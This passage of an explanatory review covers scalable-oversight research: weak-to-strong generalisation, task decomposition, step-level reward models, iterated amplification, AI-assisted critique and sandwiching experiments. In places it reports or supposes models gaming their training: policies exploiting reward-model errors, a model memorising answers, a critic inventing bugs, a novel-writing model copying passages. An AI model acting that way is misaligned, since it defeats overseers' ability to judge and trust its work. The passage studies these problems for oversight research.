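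The improvement on language questions came from an extra training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer contradicted the label. In chess, the researchers used a chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one. For preferences, they first trained the student to reproduce the ChatGPT conversations, good and bad answers alike, without showing it which ones people preferred. None of the three methods helped everywhere. The confidence term also relies on the student's first guess being mostly right, since it would also strengthen confident mistakes.

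The students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language questions and 5 on preferences, but identifying the peak requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues would expect a student with unlimited data to imitate its supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero.

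The experiments also left out the reinforcement learning stage. They measured how accurately a student reward model predicted preferences, but did not train a policy to raise the scores it gave. Even a high PGR therefore wouldn't show that the reward model is safe to train against.

### Why human mistakes may be easier to copy

Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. This encouraging result may not carry over to human supervisors, because human mistakes are probably easier for a large model to learn than a small model's mistakes. A language model's original training gives it little practice at predicting small models' mistakes, but a great deal at predicting what people write, including when they are wrong. The model may therefore already contain something close to a human simulator.

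In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues found that student models generalised better when the errors in the labels were harder to imitate. If human errors are easier to imitate than those of a small model, the published PGR figures overstate how well human supervision would work. Burns and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing it with people, for example by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise today's strongest models.

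The correct answers were also easier for the student to find than they might be in future. Many of the language questions resemble things people discuss online, such as simple science questions. The student had probably been trained on good answers to similar questions before it got any weak labels, but a future model won't have been trained on the answer to a problem that nobody has solved.

Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a much better vision model that had learned from pictures without category labels. The better model clearly outperformed AlexNet after this training. This is some evidence that weak labels can draw out knowledge that a model never saw written down, though people find these pictures easy to classify.

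### Weak supervision since 2025

Later researchers adopted the same three training steps, according to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical limits on what the student can achieve. These limits depend heavily on the supervisor, which has to be fairly accurate, with confidence that roughly matches how often it is right. The paper also warns against training the student for too long on weak labels.

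One of its results is that, under certain assumptions, a student predicting quantities will be more accurate than its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Suppose the truth is a straight line and the student can only draw straight lines. If the supervisor's points scatter around the truth, the best line through them will be closer to the truth than the points are. But if the supervisor's points are all exactly 2 units too high, they also form a straight line, so the student will copy them perfectly and be no more accurate than its supervisor. This is a simple example of Yudkowsky's regular error, because the student can only discard errors that don't fit a pattern it is able to learn.

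Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied reinforcement learning where an automatic check rewards correct final answers. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems, science problems and graph puzzles. They weakened the supervision by using very few problems, corrupting the answer key, or replacing it with a reward based on the model's own outputs.

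After training on only eight maths problems, a Qwen model specialised in maths gained 29.7 percentage points on a standard maths test before its training reward levelled off. It also gained 10.5 points on difficult science questions. A Llama model gained only 10.8 and 3.9 points, although it reached nearly full marks on its eight training problems after 55 steps, compared with 302 for the Qwen model. An AI judge found that the Llama model's reasoning often did not support its correct maths answers, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that the model was memorising.

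The researchers corrupted the answer key by replacing some correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Performance mostly held up when 30% of the answers were wrong. The Qwen models still improved on maths and science when 70% were wrong, but once half were wrong, Llama did worse on those subjects and Qwen did worse on graph puzzles. The difference seems to come from what the models had learned beforehand, since Qwen had seen far more maths than graph puzzles.

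This supports the hopeful reply for subjects a model already knows well. But the researchers corrupted randomly chosen answers, so nothing about a problem showed whether its answer was wrong. The experiment doesn't test errors that follow a rule, such as those of an annotator who approves every proof with a certain kind of subtle gap. The training set also contained only problems the model had solved at least once in 16 attempts.

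Rewards without an answer key mostly failed. Rewarding each model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers improved only the maths-specialised Qwen models and, temporarily, another Qwen model on science. That model collapsed after 500 steps, as it converged on a single output to maximise agreement. Rewarding a model for being certain failed in every setting.

A small Llama model could be repaired by training it on about 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text, then on worked solutions that included the reasoning. After that, it improved when trained on only eight problems, when 70% of the answers were wrong, and when the answers were chosen by majority vote. Training it on final solutions without the reasoning mostly didn't work. But all the worked solutions had correct final answers, so this method still needs a source of correct answers at an earlier stage.

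For a subject that no annotator understands, those answers could come from easier problems. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalisation: people reliably label easy cases, and the model has to extend those labels to hard ones. The Qwen results are encouraging, since a few maths problems improved performance on difficult science questions. But people already know the answers to those questions, so the results can't show whether a model would answer honestly where people would be fooled.

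### When there is no fact to look up

Christiano, Cotra and Xu deliberately restrict their problem to plain facts, such as whether a diamond is in a room. This leaves out questions that even an honest reporter couldn't look up, such as whether a patient should have the treatment with better odds of survival or the one with much less pain.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposes that the right answer to such questions is the one a person would give if they had access to all the world's knowledge, could think for as long as they liked, and had been shown their biases. Philosophers call the end point of this process reflective equilibrium. By this standard, an annotator's label can be wrong even when no measurement could settle the question, because the annotator may have answered quickly or without understanding what the pain would be like.

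This target assumes that reflection leads to a single answer. The patient might read survivors' stories first and decide to accept the pain, or read about the side effects first and decide to avoid it. The patient might then keep either decision, however much more they thought about it. Irving and Askell admit that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who rejects the idea that a person is a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone shell, so that reflection would only have to remove the errors.

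They also expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing after reflection. The right answer may depend on the community. In a trust game, for example, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to give back. Returning at least half may be correct in one community but not in another.

The hopeful reply is weaker here too. The vault's predictor had to infer what happened to the diamond to predict the video. Predicting text depends less on inferring what someone would want after unlimited reflection, because nobody has reflected for that long and written down the result. But a language model's training text does include records of people changing their minds as they learned more, and the model might extrapolate from those.

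Even ordinary judgements about happiness depend on when you ask. The *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* dialogue gives the example of a day at a theme park, where queues might take up 95% of the time but only 30% of the memory. Tyre hopes that a vast number of examples of happy people would still define the concept well enough. He would accept an AI that extended it to digital copies of people, but would be horrified if it included copies that acted happy but felt nothing. The happy people in the examples all have a living body and feelings, so the examples alone don't show which of the two matters. A model might still guess correctly from what it has read about consciousness.

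Irving and Askell suggest that an AI doesn't need to answer every such question. If it recognises that the answer depends on a disagreement between people, it can choose an action that every side would find reasonable, hand the question back for further discussion, or do nothing. They grant that a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve one way or the other, but think doing nothing is usually a safe option for long-term decisions.

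This would probably prevent some serious mistakes, but delay may be worse for the patient than either treatment. The AI would also have to detect the disagreement first. If it has learned to predict what annotators would say, it will have no reason to hesitate when they all give the same answer, even if they would have disagreed after thinking it over.

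## Splitting a task into parts that annotators can judge

Reading a 100,000-word novel takes about seven hours, so an annotator with ten minutes can't tell whether a 250-word summary of it is accurate. The same annotator could easily tell whether 100 words fairly summarise a 700-word passage. Decomposition is a way of trying to judge a large task by combining many small judgements like this one. If it works, developers don't have to hope that a reward model will extend people's standards to outputs that people can't judge.

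*Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a research organisation that tested decomposition, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. They can hand out tasks to 100 assistants who are as capable as they are, also have 15 minutes each, and seem to reply instantly. Each of those assistants has 100 assistants too. Together they would put in more than 2,500 hours of thinking, although nobody would work for longer than 15 minutes and most of the assistants would never learn the original question. The hypothesis behind decomposition is that a tree of people like this can answer questions, or judge answers, that are far beyond any one of them.

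### A tree of questions about one book

For the novel, the tree might look like this:

| Level | What the annotator reads | Number of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 700-word passage and a 100-word summary of it | 144 |
| 2 | Twelve of those summaries in order, and a 150-word summary of them | 12 |
| 3 | The twelve summaries from level 2, and a 250-word summary of the book | 1 |

No annotator has to read more than about 2,050 words. The total reading is longer than the book, but many people can share it. Developers training a model to write the summaries can also check only a sample.

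The annotator at level 3 judges the final summary against the twelve summaries below it, and has to assume that those are right. If the heroine's sister only leaves town but a level 1 summary has her die, the level 3 annotator may approve a final summary that includes her death. The annotator can trace the death down through the tree to the original passage, but needs a reason to suspect it.

### Summaries of whole novels in 2021

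Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 this way:

1. A program cut each book into passages. Annotators wrote summaries of some passages, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. Annotators compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and the researchers used these labels for RLHF.
3. The program joined the model's summaries of about 10 to 13 consecutive passages. Annotators wrote and compared summaries of the joined text, and the model trained on those too.
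4. The same model repeated this at higher levels until one summary covered the whole book. It also saw earlier summaries from the same level, so that it knew the story so far.

For the final test, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which the model could not have seen in training. Two annotators read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5. People's summaries sometimes got the same scores, but on average were significantly better than the model's.

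The summaries often read like a list of events. The best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* by a version trained only by imitation suddenly introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, then moves on to Middle East policy. Another mistake came from a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* where a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage".

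Wu and colleagues also point out that a novel may build up love or resentment through dozens of small details, each too minor to mention in its chapter's summary. Every chapter summary could be good, and the final summary would still leave out the main theme. The ratings are consistent with this concern, since whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries at any single level of the tree did when annotators judged them against their own source text. The researchers attribute the drop to errors that accumulate on the way up. A model trained on the whole tree did only about as well as one trained on just the first small branch of each book's tree, so training on the higher levels didn't fix the problem.

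Splitting the task saved a lot of labour. The researchers estimate that each label would have cost over 50 times as much if it came from someone who had read the whole book. But they didn't train a model on such labels, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the lost quality came from splitting the task and how much from the weakness of GPT-3, which had to work in pieces because it could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can take in a whole novel at once, but the people who judge their summaries still don't have seven hours to spend on each one.

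### People who saw only one part

Ought's early experiments used people at every position in the tree. *Solving math problems by relay* describes the first, in which players worked on mathematical programming puzzles from September to November 2018. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen the problem. The groups solved some of the puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

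One player recalls spending all ten minutes reading a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. The same player did best when somebody had already separated out a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. An organiser thinks that little follows from the results, because the puzzles, the teams or the software might each have been to blame. Still, the player's account shows that somebody has to understand the problem well enough to split it, and that ten minutes may be too short for that. This difficulty is easy to miss in the thought experiment.

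Ought (2020) ran a more controlled test, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which is closer to preference annotation because participants judged arguments rather than solving problems. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim with smaller claims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges found any step unlikely, the whole claim counted as false.

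With two levels of argument, this procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so 69% of its verdicts were right. When judges saw only the claim, 55% of verdicts were right, which is close to guessing. However, Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results, and two other rules gave 59% and 55%.

Under one of those rules, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them they had overlooked a missing piece of evidence. For example, one expert claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The expert supported this with claims about the film's politics, the ban, and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. These sounded right, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations,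 which could not show that something was absent.

Other claims failed because the evidence for them was spread out. One paragraph about a film describes a string of small humiliations in its heroine's life, and anyone who reads it can tell that the critic likes the film. No single sentence conveys much about the film's quality, so an expert would struggle to prove that the critic likes it to a judge who saw only short extracts.

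### Labelling each step of a solution

A written solution to a maths problem already comes in parts. Developers can label only the final answer (outcome supervision) or every step (process supervision). Suppose the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator x, and the fraction equals 2/5. A model correctly derives 5x = 6x − 14 but then writes x = 7. An outcome label records that the answer is wrong, since x is 14. Step labels also record that everything before the last line was correct. If another solution reaches 14 through two mistakes that cancel, its outcome label will be positive, but a careful annotator labelling each step will mark the first mistake.

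In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared the two approaches. Annotators marked steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake, and produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score a solution. The answers it chose from another model's many attempts were correct on 78.2% of 500 difficult test problems.

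On over 200 questions from newer science and maths exams, with 100 attempts at each, the reward model trained on steps chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time. The one trained on outcomes did so 63.8% of the time, and taking the most common answer gave 61.3%. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so a smaller experiment varied only the type of label. Step labels also gave better results there, although the large reward model supplied them instead of people.

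This is good evidence that step labels carry more information, at least for this kind of maths, though an earlier study found little difference on grade-school problems. The result is weaker evidence about annotators who don't know the answer, because Lightman and colleagues mostly showed annotators convincing solutions with a wrong final answer, which they could find only with the answer key. They estimate that this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. They also didn't train a policy against the reward model, so the results don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit it.

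Researchers have since tried to avoid paying people to label steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists AI judges and sampled continuations as two common alternatives. With sampled continuations, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. This is cheaper than human labelling, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that it still depends on the final answer. It therefore can't be used on a problem whose answer is unknown. *GRAIL* (2026) adds that reward models trained on automatically generated step labels often do worse.

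Some newer methods need no step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for correctly predicting whether a whole solution is right, on the theory that this will require it to get better at checking the steps. Someone must still know which solutions are right. Formal verification tools can supply labels without an answer key, but only for steps that a computer can check.

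Step-level reward models also have the weaknesses of other reward models. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on these models' scores can exploit errors in them. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing step-level reward models usually fail on maths problems harder than those in the standard training sets, and do worse than a general language model asked to criticise each step. This weakens the case for training a reward model on steps people can check and then using it on steps they can't.

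Outside mathematics, it can be unclear what a correct step is. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes this problem with AI agents, whose individual actions researchers have to judge by the eventual outcome. For example, deleting a file may be sensible if the agent made a backup and disastrous if it didn't. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step checking to laboratory protocols and evaluates each step and the whole protocol separately.

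### Specialists who can only rule things out

Sometimes a task can't be split, but the knowledge needed to judge it is split between people. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI's accuracy from answers that only rule out a possibility.

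Each question has K options, each with its own specialist. The researchers would pick one of the K specialists at random and ask whether that specialist's option is the answer. If the specialist says yes, they have the correct answer. If the specialist says no, they can rule out that option, which is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones because they picked the specialist at random.

Let A be the AI's accuracy, and let q be how often it picks the option that the specialist has ruled out. It can do this only when it is wrong, which has probability 1 − A. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, so the chance that the specialist ruled out the same one is 1/(K − 1). This gives

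q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and therefore A = 1 − (K − 1)q

With four options and q = 0.10, the accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. Yin and colleagues instead define q as how often the AI avoids the ruled-out option, so their formula is A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2). In this example their q is 0.90, and the accuracy is again 3 × 0.90 − 2, or 70%.

Ruling out an option provides less information than giving the answer, so the method needs more labels. With K options and accuracy A, matching the precision of one correct answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A ruled-out options. That is about 3.9 with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

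The researchers used small OpenAI models to test the formula on sets of multiple-choice questions. The table's third column uses enough ruled-out options to match the precision of 300 correct answers (120 for GPQA). The last column combines those correct answers with K − 1 times as many ruled-out options.

| Questions | Accuracy on the full answer key | Estimate from ruled-out options | Estimate from both |
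|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 59.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| MATH | 44.2% | 41.1% | 44.9% |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 83.9% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The estimates are mostly close, and least accurate on GPQA, which had the fewest labels. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from the answer key instead of asking specialists, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether specialists can rule out options reliably.

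If specialists make the same mistakes as the AI, the estimate will be too high. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, and when it picks a wrong option, the specialist responsible for that option accepts it half the time. Those cases produce no ruled-out label, so q, the share of ruled-out labels that match the AI's answer, falls from 0.10 to about 0.053, and the estimated accuracy rises to 84%.

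Yin and colleagues also used the ruled-out options as a training signal. Two search programs, ADAS and AFlow, tried different ways of chaining calls to a language model and kept those that scored best. The resulting systems beat hand-designed workflows on all three question sets. The researchers ran each search with and without the correction for K and reported the better result, which slightly inflates the scores. The correction raised ADAS's accuracy from 61.6% to 67.8% on a set of medical abstracts but lowered it from 47.2% to 42.4% on GPQA. They attribute the drop to the extra noise the correction adds. But the correction multiplies the real differences between candidates by the same factor as the noise and leaves their ranking unchanged, so some of the drop may be chance.

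The method works for questions with a fixed list of options that includes the right one. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended tasks could take this form. For instance, engineers looking for a bug could each confirm that it isn't in their own component. An unsolved problem in mathematics, however, has no such list of options.

### What no part contains

Experts also use knowledge that nobody thinks to ask them for. A mathematician may distrust a proof because the same method would prove something she knows to be false. She notices this because she is reading the whole proof. If she had seen only step 40, where the algebra is correct, she would have approved it, and no one else in the tree of subtasks would have known what to ask her.

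A large enough tree might still reach the same insight as a person who thinks about a problem for years, because that person also works in short stretches, connected by memory and notes. A few players with ten minutes each are also a poor test of a tree with thousands of members. But the tree has only what its members write down, whereas the person also remembers a great deal that never gets into the notes.

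Splitting a task also does little to reduce evaluative ignorance. One specialist could check a treatment's survival odds and another could check how painful it is, but somebody would still have to decide how much pain a better chance of survival is worth.

### Errors that accumulate

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and annotators judge each step correctly 99% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will judge all 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). If one rejected step is enough to reject the whole argument, they will therefore reject a valid argument 63% of the time and almost never accept an argument with one bad step. Ought's test had a similar imbalance with about four steps per argument, rejecting 14 of the 24 true claims. This was partly deliberate, because Ought cared most about keeping false claims out.

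Redundant checks can make up for annotators' mistakes if those mistakes are independent. If each annotator misjudges 1% of steps, a majority vote of three lowers the error rate per step to about 0.03%, and all the verdicts in a 100-step task are right 97% of the time. But if half of each annotator's mistakes are ones that everybody makes, all 100 verdicts are right only about 60% of the time, and adding more annotators barely helps.

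Ought collected an average of 7.5 judgements on each step of its two-level arguments. The judges disagreed widely, though adding more judges could reduce the effect of this. They also leaned towards believing what they read, and for most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Ought got its best results by relying on roughly the most sceptical judge of each step. It also proposed letting the second expert explain in words what was missing from an argument, but had not yet tried this.

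## Amplification and labelling with AI help

Judging one hard question may take a tree of thousands of people, which is far too expensive for training a model. Amplification keeps the person at the top and replaces everyone below with copies of the model under training. The person splits the question, the copies answer the parts, and the person combines their answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for harder questions.

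Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called this procedure iterated amplification. In its simplest form, each round has four steps:

1. The person receives a question and thinks of sub-questions that would help to answer it.
2. Copies of the current model answer the sub-questions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
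4. The developers train the model to produce that answer from the original question alone. The improved model supplies the copies for the next round.

The first three steps are the amplification, because the person and the copies can do more together than either could alone. Researchers often call the last step distillation because it compresses the team's work into one model.

### Two rounds with a card-shuffling machine

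Suppose a machine shuffles five cards the same way every time. It moves the card in position 1 to position 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 to 1. The developers want a model to predict where a card will be after many shuffles. The annotator can look up what a single shuffle does, but only has time for two steps per question.

In round 1, the model's answers are random, so the person works without it and answers only questions about two shuffles. For a card that starts in position 1, they look up that it moves to 3 and then to 5, so the answer is 5. They do the same for many other cards and machines, and the developers train the model on the answers. Each machine shuffles differently, so the model has to learn to work out two shuffles from a machine's rule.

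In round 2, the person gets a question about four shuffles. The person asks one copy of the model where a card from position 1 will be after two shuffles, and it answers 5. They ask another copy where a card from position 5 will be after two more, and it answers 4. The person gives 4 as the answer, and the developers train the model on many answers like this. The model can then answer questions about four shuffles directly, although the person never took more than two steps.

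Each further round doubles the number of shuffles, so the model reaches 64 in round 6. The person still does only two steps per question, but a mistake the model learns in an early round carries over into later rounds.

### An algorithm in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, including a version of the shuffling task with up to 64 positions. A program they had written split the questions and combined the answers, and no person took part.

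| What the model had to find | How the program split the question | Times the program did this |
|---|---|---|
| An item's position after up to 63 shuffles | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| The value of a variable defined by two others | Find the value of each, then combine them | 6,000 |
| The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fill one gap in the pattern with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
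| The label of the group that a point belongs to | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask about that | 20,000 |
| The distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

A second model learned to imitate the program and produced most of the training data. With real people in place of the program, this would save a lot of labour.

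The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, but needed about twice as much computing power per question. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of them. The result is encouraging because the model's training targets kept changing as it improved, and it had no outside information about which answers were right.

But the program always split the questions correctly, and its single-step lookups were always accurate. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments therefore don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn from their messier attempts.

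Christiano and colleagues expect that in many important applications, developers would use the person and the copies of the model to produce a reward instead of answers to imitate. For example, a person might have to choose between two designs for a city's transport system. Copies of the model could estimate each design's cost, find the groups of passengers it serves badly, and look for risks. The person would still have to decide how to weigh cost against reliability. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model would learn these value judgements along with the facts. But if the person is unsure how to make the trade-off, the model can only learn their guess.

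The trained model may also reach its answers in a completely different way from the person, so nobody can check an answer by going through the sub-questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the person, with the current model's help, also inspects the model itself at intervals during training.

### Assistants that help people evaluate

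*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed training AI assistants to help annotators judge answers. Its method, recursive reward modelling, starts with ordinary RLHF on a task where people can judge answers without help. The resulting model helps people judge answers on a harder task. Their labels train a reward model for that task, which is used to train the next model, and the process repeats on harder tasks.

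One example is a model that writes fantasy novels. An annotator can't read two whole drafts for every label, but can say which of two plot summaries is better, or which of two reports on the spelling is more accurate. Developers can use these labels to train assistant models that summarise the plot, check the grammar or describe how the characters develop. The annotator then reads the assistants' reports on two drafts and picks the better draft, which gives an ordinary preference label for training the novel-writing model.

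The chain could continue. In software, a model that finds bugs in short functions could help people judge a model that writes whole programs. The program-writing model could then write tests to help people judge a model that designs larger systems.

The method assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is as hard as giving one. They suggest also asking the model for an explanation, since explanations are usually easier to check than to write.

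The assistants also have to check everything that matters. If none of them checks the novels for plagiarism, for example, the novelist may learn to copy good passages from other books. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model list things to check and another point out what is missing.

Their argument that the whole chain could be trustworthy works like a proof by induction. If the first model is sound, and each sound model helps people train a sound successor, then every model in the chain is sound. This requires errors to stay within limits from one model to the next, which the argument does not establish. People also do a smaller share of the evaluation at each stage, so they may be less likely to notice growing errors.

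### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of the first step of this chain, using models that predate ChatGPT. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they asked annotators to list the flaws in short summaries of one aspect of a text. Some annotators worked alone, while others also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could use, edit or ignore.

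Annotators with AI help found about 50% more flaws than those without it, in roughly the same time per flaw. They found flaws in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help. They also rated the summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6 without help.

More criticism is not necessarily better, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to spot. Annotators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid when annotators had help and 73% when they didn't.

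AI help therefore barely changed the proportion of critiques that were valid, but it increased the number that were invalid. Annotators found 0.96 valid flaws per summary with help and 0.62 without, which implies about 0.4 invalid ones with help and 0.2 without. Whether the help is worthwhile depends on how much harm the invalid critiques do. In a comparison, one could lead the annotator to pick the worse summary.

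The experiment measured critiques rather than preference labels. Saunders and colleagues first tried having annotators compare answers, but found that task more difficult to work with. The annotators could also have found most of the flaws themselves by reading the text more carefully, so the result is stronger evidence that AI help saves effort than that it replaces missing knowledge.

### Bugs found and bugs invented

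Code review is closer to the case where annotators lack knowledge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT is several generations old as of 2026.

To train a critic by RLHF, someone has to judge which of several critiques is best, which is hard without knowing what is wrong with the code. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code. Each contractor then compared critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug the critiques should mention. When the researchers used only unmodified answers, contractors agreed less often about which critique was better, and the critics trained this way were much worse.

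CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who labelled data for ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They missed more bugs mostly because they made fewer comments, but sometimes also because they lacked knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes rather than inserted ones, contractors preferred the model's critique to the human one in 63% of cases.

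However, the models invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than people working without it. The researchers could make the critic more thorough or more cautious, but they didn't know which balance would give the best training labels.

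They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that an annotator had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these reviews the reviewer said the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person reviewed answers that had been rated flawless but saw no critique, they rated them that poorly only 6% of the time.

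This comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged as suspicious. These answers also had no ground truth, so some of the lower ratings may come from people accepting a nonexistent problem that the critic reported. The inserted bugs are better evidence because the researchers knew they were there.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted labels. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that a critic may introduce new, consistent biases. Such biases could make majority labels less accurate even if each annotator becomes more accurate. Suppose 11 annotators each pick the better of two programs 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will be right about 92% of the time. If a critic raises each annotator's accuracy to 85%, but every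 remaining mistake comes from a false critique that misleads all 11, the majority will be right only 85% of the time. Real annotators wouldn't all be misled together, but developers should still measure how often assisted annotators make the same mistakes, as well as how often they are right.

### Working with an unreliable assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt at sandwiching from Anthropic, participants had an ordinary chat with a model instead of reading its critiques. They had up to five minutes to answer each multiple-choice question. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, or from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. The model had broad knowledge but made frequent mistakes.

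| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| A person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

One person working with the model did better than either did alone. The assistant closed about 55% of the gap between a person alone and the experts on MMLU, and about 63% on QuALITY. The MMLU participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation between questions to check whether its answers were consistent. The QuALITY participants asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up in the story.

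Participants also became more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they didn't know enough to check them.

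Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which simple explanations from an AI generally made people trust it too much, so the people and the AI performed worse together. People also did worse when they saw the AI's answer before attempting the problem themselves. An annotation system could therefore ask annotators for their own judgement before showing them any help, though this would take longer.

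The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who did far better than the rest without help, because sandwiching requires people who need the help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn when to trust the model. Annotators labelling answers that nobody can check would not get this feedback. Participants' accuracy improved by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, but they may have learned the most useful lessons early on.

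The model was also weak enough that people could contribute. A leading model in 2026 would probably answer most of these questions correctly by itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would still add anything to an assistant much more capable than they are.

### Whether good values survive each round

Even if assistance makes labels more accurate, repeated training may gradually produce a model whose aims differ from those of the people who supervised it. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky objected to iterated amplification, and Christiano replied to each objection.

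Yudkowsky argues that a system made of well-meaning parts may not be well-meaning as a whole. He imagines a vast bureaucracy of people who each work for one day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole task. If the bureaucracy can do something that none of its members understands, none of them can tell whether it is doing so for good or ill. He compares this to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room produces fluent Chinese. If the room orders food at a restaurant, the order won't reflect the person's own tastes.

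Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He thinks a system becomes misaligned only when something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak models that don't do this, combine them without introducing such optimisation, and repeat the process. A commenter objected that there is always some pressure towards misaligned goals, as there is when one person works for another. Christiano replied that he aimed to remove this pressure but did not claim to have done so.

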